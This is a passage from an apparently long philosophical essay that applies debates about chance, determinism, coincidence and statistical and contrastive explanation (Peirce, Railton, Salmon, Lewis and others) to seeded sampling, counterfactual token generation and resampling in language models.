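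A pseudorandom generator does something similar to seeds. In the toy version, seeds 2, 5, 12 and 15 give "no" and the other twelve give "yes". Someone who uses only seeds from 0 to 7 gets "no" from two of the eight, as does someone who uses only even seeds or only odd ones. It takes a contrived choice, such as using 7 every time, to change that proportion. Real generators scramble their seeds far more thoroughly, so users can choose seeds in many careless ways and still get results that reflect the network's probabilities.

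The method turns nearly any distribution over starting speeds into the same distribution over colours, but it needs an initial distribution, and a critic can ask whether that distribution is objective. Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, values the method because it could support claims about what the frequencies would have been in other trials, but argues that the arbitrary functions themselves are of little philosophical use and replaces them with something else. This problem is smaller for the sampler than for the universe, because an engineer can check how a server chooses its seeds.

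The sampler also differs from both the atom and the coin in where its probability comes from.

| | Radioactive atom | Coin toss | Seeded sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone replay the exact event? | No | In principle, but hardly in practice | Yes, with the same seed and arithmetic |
| What does knowing the starting state (for the sampler, the seed) do to one's confidence? | Nothing, on the standard reading | Moves it close to 0 or 1 | Moves it to 0 or 1 |
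| How do people learn the probability? | Mostly by counting decays | By counting tosses, or from the coin's symmetry | From the forward pass, before any draw |

The last row affects how people handle surprises. If a large sample of atoms decays faster than expected, physicists may have to revise the half-life. If the example model answered "no" in 3,500 of 10,000 runs with different seeds, nobody would revise the 26.9%. The expected number is 2,690, give or take about 44, so an engineer would go looking for a bug in the sampler or the seeds. (For long answers the contrast is weaker, since people have to estimate those probabilities from repeated runs.)

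### Seeds from physical noise

A simple program may take its seed from the computer's clock. Operating systems often mix in physical noise, or "entropy", such as the exact timing of hardware events, and some machines have a circuit that generates this noise. If a server takes its seeds from a quantum device, the model's answer does depend on chance in the sense that decay does, but only until the device produces the seed.

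Lewis gave an example of how chances change over time. Someone enters a labyrinth at 11:00, tosses a coin at every junction, and has a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. By 11:30 the person has strayed and the chance has fallen to 26%. By 11:45 it has risen to 78%, and from 11:49, when the person arrives, it is 100%. Similarly, with a quantum seed, the chance of "no" is 27% until the device fires. After that it is 0 or 1 at the level of physics and code, possibly before the network has processed a single token, because the rest of the noise is calculated from the seed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any seed picked by chance yields a sequence that comes about by chance but still isn't random.

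With a 64-bit seed and everything else fixed, a prompt can also have at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different answers, because there are only that many seeds. The softmax formula gives a probability above zero to all of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible continuations of 20 tokens, but almost none of them can be produced by any seed. By the requirement that a chance above zero implies a real possibility, the probabilities of the continuations that no seed produces are not chances, even if the seed comes from a decaying atom. For a one-word answer, the discrepancy is negligible.

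Physical seeds make a sampler harder to predict, which matters for security, but the reason "no" has a probability of 27% is the same whether or not the seeds are physical. A user who compared answers from quantum seeds with answers from a good pseudorandom source would see the same frequencies.

### Have language models become indeterministic?

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025) go further in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, arguing that large language models have acquired an "intrinsic indeterminism" that classical computers lack and that doesn't depend on the seed. They attribute it to rounding, the arbitrary order in which parallel hardware carries out operations, and the chaotic dynamics of deep networks, which amplify the tiny differences. They call these computations "mortal" because nobody can repeat such a run exactly, and suggest that this could bring language models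 closer to living things and perhaps to genuine understanding.

The argument's premises are partly right, but they do not establish indeterminism in the philosophers' sense. A system is indeterministic if it can be in exactly the same state twice and go on to do different things. When a server's answers vary at temperature 0, the state has usually differed too, because the batch has changed. Chaos does not support the argument either, since a chaotic system can be fully deterministic and merely hard to predict. Physical noise might introduce a little real chance into the last digits of a logit through GPU operations whose order depends on timing, but a typical forward pass contains no such operations.

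Karelin and colleagues concede that one can still trace the source of the variation and that deterministic algorithms exist, though these are usually slower. They think complete determinism may be impractical for the largest models. It is now more likely to be practical because of engines built since then, though repeatability across different hardware remains difficult.

They also propose a test for whether unpredictability plays a constructive role in a system. If someone can remove the randomness without affecting the system's behaviour, it had no such role. Using batch-invariant kernels comes close to running this test on the rounding differences, and there is no sign that the kernels made the model's answers in the Feynman runs any less informed.

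## Does the absence of a law need explaining?

Suppose the example model answers yes, yes, no, yes, no, yes, yes, yes over eight runs with different seeds, and nobody can find a rule for when "no" comes up. In *The Architecture of Theories* (1891), the American philosopher and scientist Charles Peirce argued that regularity needs explaining, contrary to the natural assumption that there must be a hidden rule here, or at least a reason why there isn't one. He wrote that a coin that lands sometimes heads and sometimes tails needs no particular explanation, but if it lands heads every time, we want to know how that came about. "Law is par excellence the thing that wants a reason", he concluded. A law, in this sense, is a general regularity that covers many cases and takes fewer words to state than a list of them.

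Ten heads in a row need explaining partly because a two-headed coin could have produced them. Their improbability alone isn't enough, since a fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing any particular sequence of ten, including HTTHHTHTTH. If one coin in a thousand has two heads, someone who sees ten heads in a row should be about 51% confident that the coin is two-headed. No common defect would similarly explain HTTHHTHTTH.

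A lack of uniformity sometimes needs explaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2010) gives the example of a market trader who quotes three customers five dollars, one dollar and ten dollars for a pound of the same cucumbers. The customers will want to know why, because they expect a stall to have one price. Engineers similarly expected a model at temperature 0 to give the same output each time, and batch size turned out to explain the variation. Peirce could reply that a single price is itself a regularity with a reason behind it, since the trader sets it. Still, his rule works so well for the coin partly because everybody already knows that tossing gives mixed results.

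### From the coin to real chance

Peirce applied his rule that laws need reasons to the laws of nature, and argued that the only possible explanation for them is that they evolved. Evolved laws would not hold exactly, so events would constantly depart from them a little, by absolute chance. He later called this doctrine tychism, from the Greek word for chance. In the philosopher Ian Hacking's summary, Peirce believed that the world is irreducibly chancy and that its apparently universal laws are a by-product.

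Peirce defended absolute chance in "The Doctrine of Necessity Examined" (1892), which appears in the collection *Chance, Love, and Logic* (1923). He had spent years making precise physical measurements, and he pointed out that no measurement can show that a law holds exactly. More precise observations show small, irregular departures from the law more clearly, and physicists attribute these to error. Peirce didn't claim that the physicists were wrong. His argument shows that exact laws are unproven, but not that none exist.

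His other main argument is a conversation about dice. The opponent says that chance is only a name for unknown causes. Every throw obeys the same mechanical laws, and the results differ because the dice lie differently in the box and the player shakes it differently. The opponent adds that the laws never increase the variety in a system. Describing the system at any moment takes six numbers per particle, three for position and three for velocity, and that count never changes. Peirce replies that all the variety in the universe must then have arrived "in one dose" at the beginning, and that nobody has explained it. He finds it more plausible that new variety keeps appearing.

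A seeded sampler matches the opponent's description, whether or not the universe does. The toy generator turns its 16 possible seeds into 16 different next numbers, so running it never adds variety. If the prompt stays the same, all the variety in the answers comes from the seeds.

The observation about the coin doesn't depend on tychism. Someone who believes that mechanics determines every toss can still agree that a mixture of heads and tails needs no special explanation. To argue from this to absolute chance, Peirce has to assume that laws can only have arisen by evolution and that evolved laws are inexact. Neither assumption is obvious. Physicists often explain one exact law by deriving it from another. Peirce could fairly ask what explains the deeper law, but the answer need not involve chance.

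### Must every fact have a reason?

Peirce admitted that absolute chance explains only why there is irregularity in general, not why any particular lawless event happens. He could accept this because he thought that general facts should be intelligible but single events need not be. The principle of sufficient reason is stricter because, in its simplest form, it requires a reason for every fact. The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who named the principle, required a reason why each thing is "thus and not otherwise", though he thought that people usually cannot know the reason.

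For a seeded sampler, the conflict here is smaller than it seems. The prompt, the weights and the seed together determine the "no" on the third run, so it has a reason. Peirce's point about the coin is that such a result needs no *particular* explanation, and a fact can have a reason that nobody needs to look for. The conflict is real for events like radioactive decay. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when an atom decays, so a defender of the principle has to reject that reading or weaken the principle.

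The French philosopher Émilie du Châtelet defended the principle in 1740 by arguing that without it, she could not be sure her room was still as she had left it, even if nobody had been in, because everything might have moved for no reason. Nor could she conclude from a balanced pair of scales that two balls weighed the same, since the weight of one might change at any instant. This is a good argument against a world where anything can happen at any time, but it is less persuasive against events that have stable odds and no individual reasons. Archaeologists can date old bones by their carbon-14 even if there is no reason why any individual atom decays when it does, because they rely on the half-life. The half-life is a regularity, which is the kind of fact for which Peirce wanted a reason.

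Critics of the principle say that some facts are brute, meaning that they have no explanation. Asking for the reason behind each reason can end in a brute fact, go on forever, or arrive at something that explains itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that all three look awkward for the principle's defenders. The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza accepted an endless chain of causes, provided that the chain as a whole rested on a self-explaining God. The principle also seems to need a reason of its own, and attempts to prove it have mostly failed. The chain of reasons behind the model's "no" leads outside the network almost at once. The seed may have come from a clock, whose reading depended on when a user pressed a key, which had earlier causes of its own. Somebody studying the network can stop at the seed without deciding whether any fact is ultimately brute.

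A weaker version of the principle is a guide to inquiry, on which one should keep looking when a fact seems to have no explanation. This would have been good advice for engineers who had blamed the variation at temperature 0 on the unpredictable timing of processors. But it could also keep someone searching forever for a pattern among the seeds that give "no".

### When two causes make a coincidence

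Even if every event has a cause, two events may have no cause for happening together. Crane (1996) illustrates this with a story from Aristotle. A man eats spicy food, goes to a well to drink, and meets brigands who rob and kill him. There is a reason he went to the well and a reason they did, but no reason they were there at the same time. If one of the brigands had given him the spicy food to lure him there, the meeting would have had an explanation.

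Crane was reviewing Owens's *Causes and Coincidences* (1992), which defines a coincidence as an event whose parts have independent causes. On this view, if two people ask the example model the same question one morning and both get "no", that is a coincidence. Each answer has a cause in its own seed, and nothing further explains why both were "no". With independent seeds, this happens to about 7% of pairs (0.269 × 0.269).

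Lando (2017), in *Coincidence and Common Cause*, argues that the parts of a coincidence can share a cause. In her example, a boy throws a ball that bounces off one balcony and then another, each with a piano on it, and happens to strike the high A on both. One throw caused both notes, but it still seems a coincidence that they match. De Rizzo (2021), in *Explaining coincidences*, objects that the first hit helped to cause the second, and substitutes a toy aeroplane that breaks in two in mid-air, with each half landing on an A. This version seems to support Lando's claim while avoiding the objection.

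Bhogal, in *Coincidences and the Grain of Explanation* (2020), explains coincidence by a mismatch between a general fact and an over-specific explanation, rather than by independent causes. The exact path of the ball explains well why it struck a high A on each piano. It explains much less well why the two notes were the same, because they could have matched in many other ways, such as two low Gs, that have nothing to do with that path. On this account, a match is a coincidence when its only explanation is too specific in this way.

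Bhogal contrasts the pianos with a discovery by the eighteenth-century doctor John Arbuthnot, who found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of 82 years. If each year had an even chance of producing more boys, the probability of this record would be about 1 in 5 × 10²⁴. Evolution favours roughly equal numbers of males and females at maturity, and more boys die in infancy, so more boys have to be born. This is a much better explanation than a description of what determined the sex of every baby, though that could in principle explain the record too. The record is not a coincidence, because the same explanation would have held even if quite different babies had been born.

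In *On Unexplained (Modal) Patterns*, Bhogal holds that when a pattern "calls out" for explanation, we have some reason to reject theories that leave it unexplained. This is close to Peirce's remark about the coin, without the evolving laws. (The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested a similar principle for mathematics, that an outrageous apparent coincidence there has a reason.)

### When to look for a common cause

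The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a test for when a shared cause is worth looking for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020), the signal is that two events, $A$ and $B$, happen together more often than they would if they were independent:

$$p(A \text{ and } B) > p(A)\,p(B)$$

If neither event causes the other, Reichenbach held, they have a common cause, and the correlation disappears once one takes that cause into account.

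His example was a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights. In the encyclopedia's illustrative numbers, each is ill on 17% of nights, so independent illnesses would coincide on about 2.9%. They coincide on 7.3%, because the two eat together and the food is sometimes bad. When both are ill, there is about an 88% chance that the food was bad, so the double illness on any single night may be a coincidence. The test therefore supports a conclusion about the general pattern much more strongly than one about a single case.

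A language model can produce the same kind of correlation. Suppose a tester asks many different questions twice each, with separate seeds, and the probability of "no" is 90% for half of the questions and 10% for the rest. "No" comes up half the time overall, so if the two answers in a pair were unrelated, both would be "no" in 25% of pairs. The real figure is 41%, because both answers in a pair come from the same question. There is no correlation within any one question.

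If the answers within pairs were still correlated, the tester should suspect the sampler. In the yes/no example, both answers should be "no" in about 7% of pairs. If a faulty server used the same seed for both runs in each pair, the figure would be about 27%.

The test has exceptions. Two quantities that both rise over time will look related, as sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London do, although nobody thinks those two share a cause. A common cause that works by real chance can also leave its effects correlated after it is taken into account. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process succeeds 80% of the time and, whenever it succeeds, makes both a useful chemical and a pollutant. The two products are therefore correlated even when we know that the process is running. Critics have objected that no such factory exists. A seeded sampler is not an example, because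 anyone who includes the seed in the description can predict all the effects of a draw.

### What "no law" can mean

Someone who says that no law covers a set of outcomes may mean that nothing caused them. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing causes an atom to decay at one moment rather than another, so no further research would reveal why it decayed when it did.

The claim may instead be that the outcomes had causes but follow no pattern. Answers from separately seeded runs fit this description if the seeds come from unrelated sources. An engineer can trace any one answer to its seed, but this does not help predict the next answer. Aristotle's well is a small example because each arrival has its own causes and no rule connects them.

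Suppose a company numbers its customers from 1 to 1,000, tosses a coin once for each, and records "yes" or "no" in a lookup table that never changes. The mechanism is very simple, since it only finds the customer's row and reads the entry, and it completely determines every output. But someone who has memorised 999 rows can guess the last one no better than chance. Nearly all tables filled in this way are incompressible, meaning that no description much shorter than the table can reproduce its outputs.

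Unlike the separately seeded runs, the table supports predictions, because anyone who has looked up customer 417 once knows the answer for good. The table also shows that determinism doesn't guarantee a law in Peirce's sense. We can even explain the lack of a law here, because we know the clerk tossed a coin. A network that relied on many separate heuristics would fall somewhere between this table and a short rule.

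A table that looks arbitrary may still have a short rule behind it, as the toy generator's outputs do. Similarly, Peirce's opponent in the conversation about dice argues that a hidden relation between the particles might allow fewer numbers to describe the whole system, and that this relation would persist over time while becoming harder to see. So when someone concludes that there is no law, they have often shown only that their search did not find one.

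### The mixture and the 73%

The eight answers at the start of this section fit the description of causes without a pattern. The seed explains each "no", but there doesn't have to be a further reason why "no" came up on the third and fifth runs and not on the second and seventh. A sampler with these probabilities should give mixed answers. Eight "no" answers in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 36,000, so an engineer who saw them would have good reason to check the seeds.

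The stable 73% does need explaining. A list of all the seeds would explain every answer in a series of 10,000 runs, but almost any other seeds would have given nearly the same share. Explaining the share with that list would be like explaining Arbuthnot's record baby by baby. The better explanation is that the network computes the same logit gap on every run and the sampler's draws spread out evenly.

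That explains why the share is stable, but not why it is 73%. The figure depends on the temperature and on how the network arrives at a gap of 1. Peirce's rule is of limited help in explaining the gap, because one gap for one prompt is a single fact. Given only the 73%, the gap could be as arbitrary as the clerk's entry for customer 417.

The case would be stronger if the model output "yes" about 73% of the time for each of fifty different wordings of the question. Each wording requires a different computation, so if the fifty results had unrelated explanations, their agreement would look like a huge coincidence. A researcher would then have good reason to look for a mechanism that the fifty computations share.

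## Can one sampled answer be explained, or only its probability?

If a model uses the same mechanism for fifty wordings of a question, that mechanism could explain why the model usually answers "yes". It is less clear how the mechanism would help explain a single run that answered "no". Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether anyone can explain an individual outcome of a chance process, or only its probability. They mostly had atoms, coins and patients in mind. A sampler is an unusual case because it looks like a chance process from outside, but an engineer can rerun it with the same random numbers.

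### Does an explanation have to make the answer likely?

The philosopher Carl Hempel thought of an explanation as an argument that gives good reason to expect the event. Salmon (1971) repeats one of Hempel's examples in *Statistical Explanation*: John Jones recovered quickly from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin, and almost all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin. The argument makes the recovery highly probable, as Hempel required, but not certain.

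By this standard, nobody can explain the "no", because the facts about the prompt and the model make "yes" more likely. Almost any particular answer of several hundred tokens has a very low probability, so nobody could explain it either, even though the model had to output something. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, makes a similar objection using a wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. Hempel could explain why the wheel stopped on red, but not why it stopped at any particular place.

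Hempel also required people explaining a case to use everything relevant that they know about it. Railton illustrates this with glandular fever, which gives 99% of patients swollen glands. That seems to explain why Jones's glands swelled. But suppose we then learn that Jones has had the disease before without swelling, and that 90% of such patients don't swell the second time either. The swelling becomes inexplicable, though nothing about Jones's body has changed. With the "no", extra knowledge makes an explanation possible: a user who doesn't know the seed can't explain the answer, while an engineer who knows that the seed was 5 can deduce it. Salmon (1974), in *Comments on 'Hempel's ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, remarks that if God tried to explain an event in Hempel's statistical way, the explanation would turn out to be deductive. This is awkward for atoms, which may behave by chance,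 but accurate for a sampler, whose output can be deduced once the seed is known.

Jeffrey (1969), in *Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference*, replied to Hempel that understanding a chance outcome means understanding the process behind it. He wrote, in a passage Railton quotes, that "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome". Someone who knows why the logits are 1 and 0, and how the sampler uses them, therefore understands a "no" as well as a "yes". Jeffrey accepted Hempel's arguments only for outcomes so probable that people can treat them as certain. Railton sees no reason for this exception, because if the understanding lies in the process, the size of the probability shouldn't matter.

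Salmon objected to Hempel that a high probability isn't enough either. A man who regularly takes his wife's birth control pills is very unlikely to become pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, because he wouldn't have become pregnant without them. Salmon proposed instead that a factor helps to explain an outcome if it is statistically relevant, meaning that it raises or lowers the outcome's probability. Suppose an atom decays in a mixture of polonium-214, with a half-life of a fraction of a millisecond, and uranium-238, with a half-life of 4.5 billion years. The decay is far less probable given that the atom was uranium, but Salmon still counts that fact as part of the explanation.

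Suppose half the runs in a server's log used a temperature of 1 and the other half used 0.5. The probability of "no" is 26.9% in the first half, 11.9% in the second, and 19.4% overall. Temperature is therefore relevant to the answer, while the day of the week presumably isn't. Salmon wanted to keep dividing cases until no further factor changed the probability. For uranium atoms, the dividing can stop almost at once, since physicists have strong reason to think that the atoms don't differ in any way that affects their decay. Runs of the same prompt at the same temperature still have to be divided by seed, because each seed either always gives "no" or never does.

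In *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, a later history of the debate, Salmon traces much of the disagreement to two ideas of what an explanation is for. One is to show that an event was to be expected, and the other is to show how it fits into the patterns and mechanisms of the world. The two are nearly equivalent in a deterministic world, but they can conflict when outcomes are probabilistic. This particular "no" was not to be expected, yet it fits the pattern of a process that gives "no" in 27% of runs. Salmon and Railton both chose the second idea, which is the better one for language models because nearly all their long answers are improbable.

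### "And it did"

Railton set out in detail what an explanation of an improbable event would contain. Railton's example is a uranium-238 nucleus that emits an alpha particle during some short interval, although such nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average. The explanation starts from quantum theory, which implies that a particle inside the nucleus has a small probability of escaping in any given period. From this, Railton deduces that this nucleus had a certain tiny probability of decaying in that interval, and adds in parentheses that it did decay then.

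The same explanation for the model would be that the forward pass produced logits of 1 and 0, the softmax function at temperature 1 turned them into a 26.9% probability of "no", and so this run had a 26.9% probability of answering "no". (And it did.)

The parenthesis can look like cheating, because it asserts what needed explaining. Railton replies that if the process really is a matter of chance, there is nothing more to find, and anyone who insists on a further reason wants "chances without chance". The parenthesis also lets the explanation extend to later events. A decay can explain a mark on a nearby photographic plate, but a tiny probability of a decay can't. Similarly, if the model then justifies its answer, the "no" that the sampler picked helps explain the justification, because that "no" is now part of the text the network processes.

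However, Railton meant this account only for truly indeterministic processes, writing that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance". Railton says that if uranium nuclei came in two hidden types with different decay rates, the single rate physicists had been using would still predict the behaviour of large samples, but it would be false as a law about each nucleus. Seeds are hidden types of this kind. The statement "Every run of this prompt has a 26.9% probability of answering 'no'" predicts the frequencies very well, but by Railton's standard it is false of every run.

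Philosophers who accept that chances can exist at the level of prompts, even if the code is deterministic, can keep Railton's explanation as it stands. *Indeterministic Explanation I* instead reinterprets apparently statistical explanations of deterministic events as "non-specific" deductive ones. For the model, such an explanation might be that the seed was one of those that lead to "no", without specifying which.

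### Why "no" rather than "yes"?

In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. Chance events have causal histories too, so they can be explained. But Lewis distinguishes the plain question "Why did this happen?" from the contrastive question "Why did this happen rather than that?" An answer to the contrastive question must cite something in the actual history that would have been missing if the alternative had happened. For example, Lewis went to Melbourne in 1979, rather than to Oxford or Uppsala, because Monash University had invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause of the trip, but it would have been just as much a cause of a trip to Oxford.

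Lewis argues that the contrastive question, why one outcome happened rather than another, has no answer for a real chance event. If an atom decays today, its history up to that moment is the same as it would have been if the atom had survived. This is true whatever the probabilities were, so even a 99% probability of decay would not explain why the atom decayed rather than survived. *The Explanation of Chance Events* argues that a chance event can have an informative explanation and still, in a sense, happen for no reason.

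The seeded sampler is different because, by Lewis's test, we can explain why it gave one answer rather than another. If the seed was 5 and the answer was "no", the causal history includes that 5, which would have been missing from a run that answered "yes". If a quantum device supplied the seed, the seed still explains the answer, but nobody can say why the device produced 5 rather than 7.

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls it an untenable compromise to allow explanations of chance events but not contrastive ones. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, gives Hitchcock's criterion. Leaving out background assumptions, a fact $X$ is relevant to why $E$ happened rather than $A$ when

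$$P(E \mid X \text{ and } (E \text{ or } A)) \neq P(E \mid E \text{ or } A)$$

That is, given that one of the two outcomes happened, knowing $X$ changes the odds between them. In the server's log, a temperature of 1 raises the probability of "no" from 19.4% to 26.9%. By this criterion, the temperature is relevant to why a run answered "no" rather than "yes", even if nothing determined the answer.

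Sober thinks this confuses being relevant to a contrast with explaining it. On Sober's account, $X$ explains why $E$ happened rather than $A$ only if $X$ describes causes of the outcome and makes $E$ more probable than $A$. A coin's fairness therefore doesn't explain why it landed heads rather than tails, and neither does a bias towards tails. The temperature fails this test because "yes" is still the more likely answer at a temperature of 1. This seems right, because someone who learns that the run used the higher temperature will still want to know why it gave the less likely answer.

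However, the network's computation can explain some contrasts. Sober considers an urn with 20% green balls and 80% red balls. The urn's contents explain why someone drew a green ball rather than a purple one, but not why they drew a green ball rather than a red one. Similarly, the model's logits explain why it answered "no" rather than "banana". They also explain why it answered "yes" rather than "no" in the runs where it did, though Lewis would deny that they explain this.

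A true deterministic account explains why one outcome occurred rather than another, because it gives the actual outcome a probability of 1. But Sober points out that if someone draws 1,000 balls and gets 205 green ones, a deterministic explanation may need a separate physical account of each draw, while a 20% probability of drawing green covers all of them at once. For a sampler, the 1,000 accounts are at least very short, since each is only a seed.

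### Running the same noise on a different prompt

A fixed seed also lets researchers ask what a particular run would have done in other circumstances. In an example from *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024), a model writes that its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. An engineer can change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue, but the sampler will then draw new noise. In the paper's illustration, the model then thanks the user for asking and requests the user's favourite colour, which it might also have done after "blue". With the original noise, it writes that purple is the colour of lavender.

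Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use Judea Pearl's hierarchy to distinguish interventions from counterfactuals. An intervention changes something in a system and produces new, unrelated outcomes. A counterfactual is what an outcome that has already occurred would have been if something had been different. Answering a counterfactual question about a model means changing the prompt, the text or the weights while keeping the noise of the original run.

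Reusing the seed is not enough if the engineer feeds the edited text back to the model as a new prompt. The generator then starts again from its first number, although the model is already several words into its answer. Chatzi and colleagues therefore store the generator's internal state at every token, which takes only 16 numbers in one popular software library. Their program can use this state to recreate the noise for the whole vocabulary. They tested the method on two models with 8 billion parameters and used it, among other things, to look for biases about demographic groups.

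In the earlier example of Gumbel-max sampling, the noise added to the logits was 0.2 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no", so the answer is "no" unless the logit for "yes" is more than 1.3 above the logit for "no". Suppose a rewording of the prompt had raised this gap from 1 to 1.2. The probability of "yes" would have risen from 73.1% to 76.9%, but with the same noise the answer would still have been "no". A gap of 1.4 would have changed it to "yes".

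Another run might also have answered "no" but used the sampler that lays the probabilities along a line. With a seed of 5, its random number was 0.75, just past the "yes" stretch, which ended at 0.731. With the reworded prompt, that stretch would have ended at 0.769 and the answer would have been "yes". So the two runs had the same prompt, probabilities and answer, but the rewording would have changed only the second run's answer.

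### The answer depends on the sampling method

With three possible tokens, the two methods can disagree even about how often an answer would have stayed the same. Suppose a model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the sampler picks C. We want to know whether it would still have picked C if a different prompt had changed the probabilities to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3.

If the sampler lays the tokens along a line in the order A, B, C, then C takes up the stretch from 0.7 to 1 in both cases. Any number that gave C the first time gives C again. (Statisticians call this method inverse-CDF sampling.)

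With Gumbel-max, C has to beat A and B under both sets of probabilities. A is a stronger rival under the original ones, where it is 4/3 as probable as C. B is a stronger rival under the new ones, where it is 5/3 as probable as C. The probability that C wins both times is the same as if it had to beat both rivals at their strongest in a single draw:

$$P(\text{C both times}) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{4}{3} + \frac{5}{3}} = \frac{1}{4}$$

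The original draw gives C with probability 0.3. Of the runs that gave C, 0.25/0.3, or 5/6, would therefore have given it again, and the remaining 1/6 would have switched to B.

The token a number gives also depends on the order of the tokens on the line. In the order A, C, B, the stretch for C runs from 0.2 to 0.5 instead of from 0.4 to 0.7, so only a third of the numbers that gave C before still do.

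| Sampling method | Still C | Switches to B | Switches to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, in the order A, B, C | Always | Never | Never |
| Line, in the order A, C, B | 1/3 | 2/3 | Never |
| Gumbel-max | 5/6 | 1/6 | Never |

All three methods give A, B and C with the right frequencies for both prompts, so someone who ran each prompt a million times with fresh noise could not tell which method the server used. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this problem is general. Two systems can respond in the same way to every possible intervention, yet what would have happened in a particular run can differ between them. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how the sampler works.

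Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice of Gumbel-max partly on the grounds that it belongs to a family of models researchers have used to describe human choices since the 1920s. For a working chatbot, an engineer can check the code to see which sampling method it uses. If the code lays the tokens along a line, that precedent is no reason to answer questions about the chatbot as though it used Gumbel-max.

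Gumbel-max does have an attractive property, which Chatzi and colleagues call counterfactual stability. If the sampler picked one token, a change of prompt can make it pick another only if the other token's probability grew by a larger factor. So C can be replaced by B, whose probability grew by two thirds, but never by A, whose probability halved, because C's total was already higher than A's and the change of prompt widened the gap. The line method doesn't guarantee this, because the picked token can be replaced when the stretches before it grow or shrink.

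Many systems sample only from a shortlist of the most probable tokens. Chatzi and colleagues note that stability can fail in this case. A token that was not on the shortlist for the original prompt may have had a very high noise value. If the new prompt puts it on the shortlist, it can win even though its probability has hardly changed.

Replaying noise also becomes harder to interpret as answers get longer. The method reuses the noise from the original answer's tenth token for the new answer's tenth token. If the edit adds a word early in the new answer, all the later noise is applied at different points in the sentence, and the two answers can diverge for reasons unrelated to the meaning of the edit.

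### When nobody recorded the noise

Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise from the text instead of storing it, a procedure they call hindsight Gumbel sampling. If the model answered "no" when the logit for "yes" was higher by 1, the noise for "no" must have exceeded the noise for "yes" by more than 1. A program can draw noise that meets this condition and apply it to the new prompt. If the gap there is 1.2, the answer would still be "no" in about 86% of draws (0.231/0.269), so the inferred noise gives only a probability where the recorded noise gave a definite answer.

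They used the method to study the side effects of altering a model. If a researcher edits a model and then generates new text, both the edit and the new noise affect the result. If the researcher reuses the original noise, any difference comes from the edit. They tried several common kinds of alteration on GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B, such as steering the model's internal activations and changing a fact it had learned. Even narrowly targeted changes had unintended effects, and alterations aimed at gender also changed unrelated text.

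McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, use inferred noise to write improved versions of students' work that still resemble the originals. Their program finds noise that would have led a language model to write the student's text, then reuses it with a prompt that specifies a score. An adjustable setting controls how strongly the old noise counts. On summaries by schoolchildren, the scores of the new versions agreed with the requested ones at 0.668, where 1 is perfect agreement, while the best of three other methods reached 0.327. One of those methods stayed closer to the students' wording, but its agreement was only 0.103. McNichols and colleagues had also trained their model for the task, so the reused noise can't explain all of the improvement over other methods.

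This is a useful writing tool, but it doesn't show what would have happened in any actual run. No language model wrote the students' summaries, so the noise belongs to an imaginary run, and turning the dial changes that run too.

### What a noise value explains

When the logits are 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the sampler answers "no" exactly when the noise for "no" exceeds the noise for "yes" by more than 1. Explaining the answer by saying that the noise difference exceeded 1 is therefore almost the same as saying that the sampler drew "no". The exact difference of 1.3 adds a little, because it shows that the logit gap would have had to grow by more than 0.3 to change the answer.

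Lewis thinks that even a stock example of an empty explanation, a doctor's claim that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", gives some information. It rules out, for instance, the possibility that opium does nothing and the merchants secretly give each patient a real sleeping drug. A noise record is informative in a similar way. If replaying it on the same weights and prompt reproduces the "no", an engineer has good evidence that nobody swapped the model or tampered with the answer.

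The noise therefore explains why this run answered "no" rather than "yes", whereas nobody can explain an atom's behaviour in this way. It doesn't explain how the model treated the question, because the generator would have produced 0.2 and 1.5 whatever the user had asked. To find out what in the prompt or the network made "no" a serious possibility, one has to explain its 26.9% probability.

The noise is even less useful for explaining a long answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an answer of 500 tokens involves 25 million noise values. Together with the logits, these values determine every token, but listing them doesn't show which few draws led to this answer rather than a very different one.

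## What does resampling show about why a model took one course?

Resampling means cutting off a model's text partway and letting the model finish it many times. Researchers can use it to find which random draws mattered in a long answer. It is especially useful for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

Suppose the example model reasons in writing and still ends with "no" in 27% of runs. One of those runs contains the sentence "The studies behind this are small." A researcher keeps the text up to and including that sentence, generates 100 continuations with fresh noise, and finds that 55 end in "no". The researcher then removes the sentence, generates 100 continuations from the point just before it, and gets 30. The sentence's effect is the shift in the distribution of outcomes, here 25 percentage points:

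$$\text{effect}(s_i) = P(\text{no} \mid s_1, \ldots, s_i) - P(\text{no} \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

where $s_1$ to $s_i$ are the sentences so far. If there are more than two possible outcomes, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero when they are identical.

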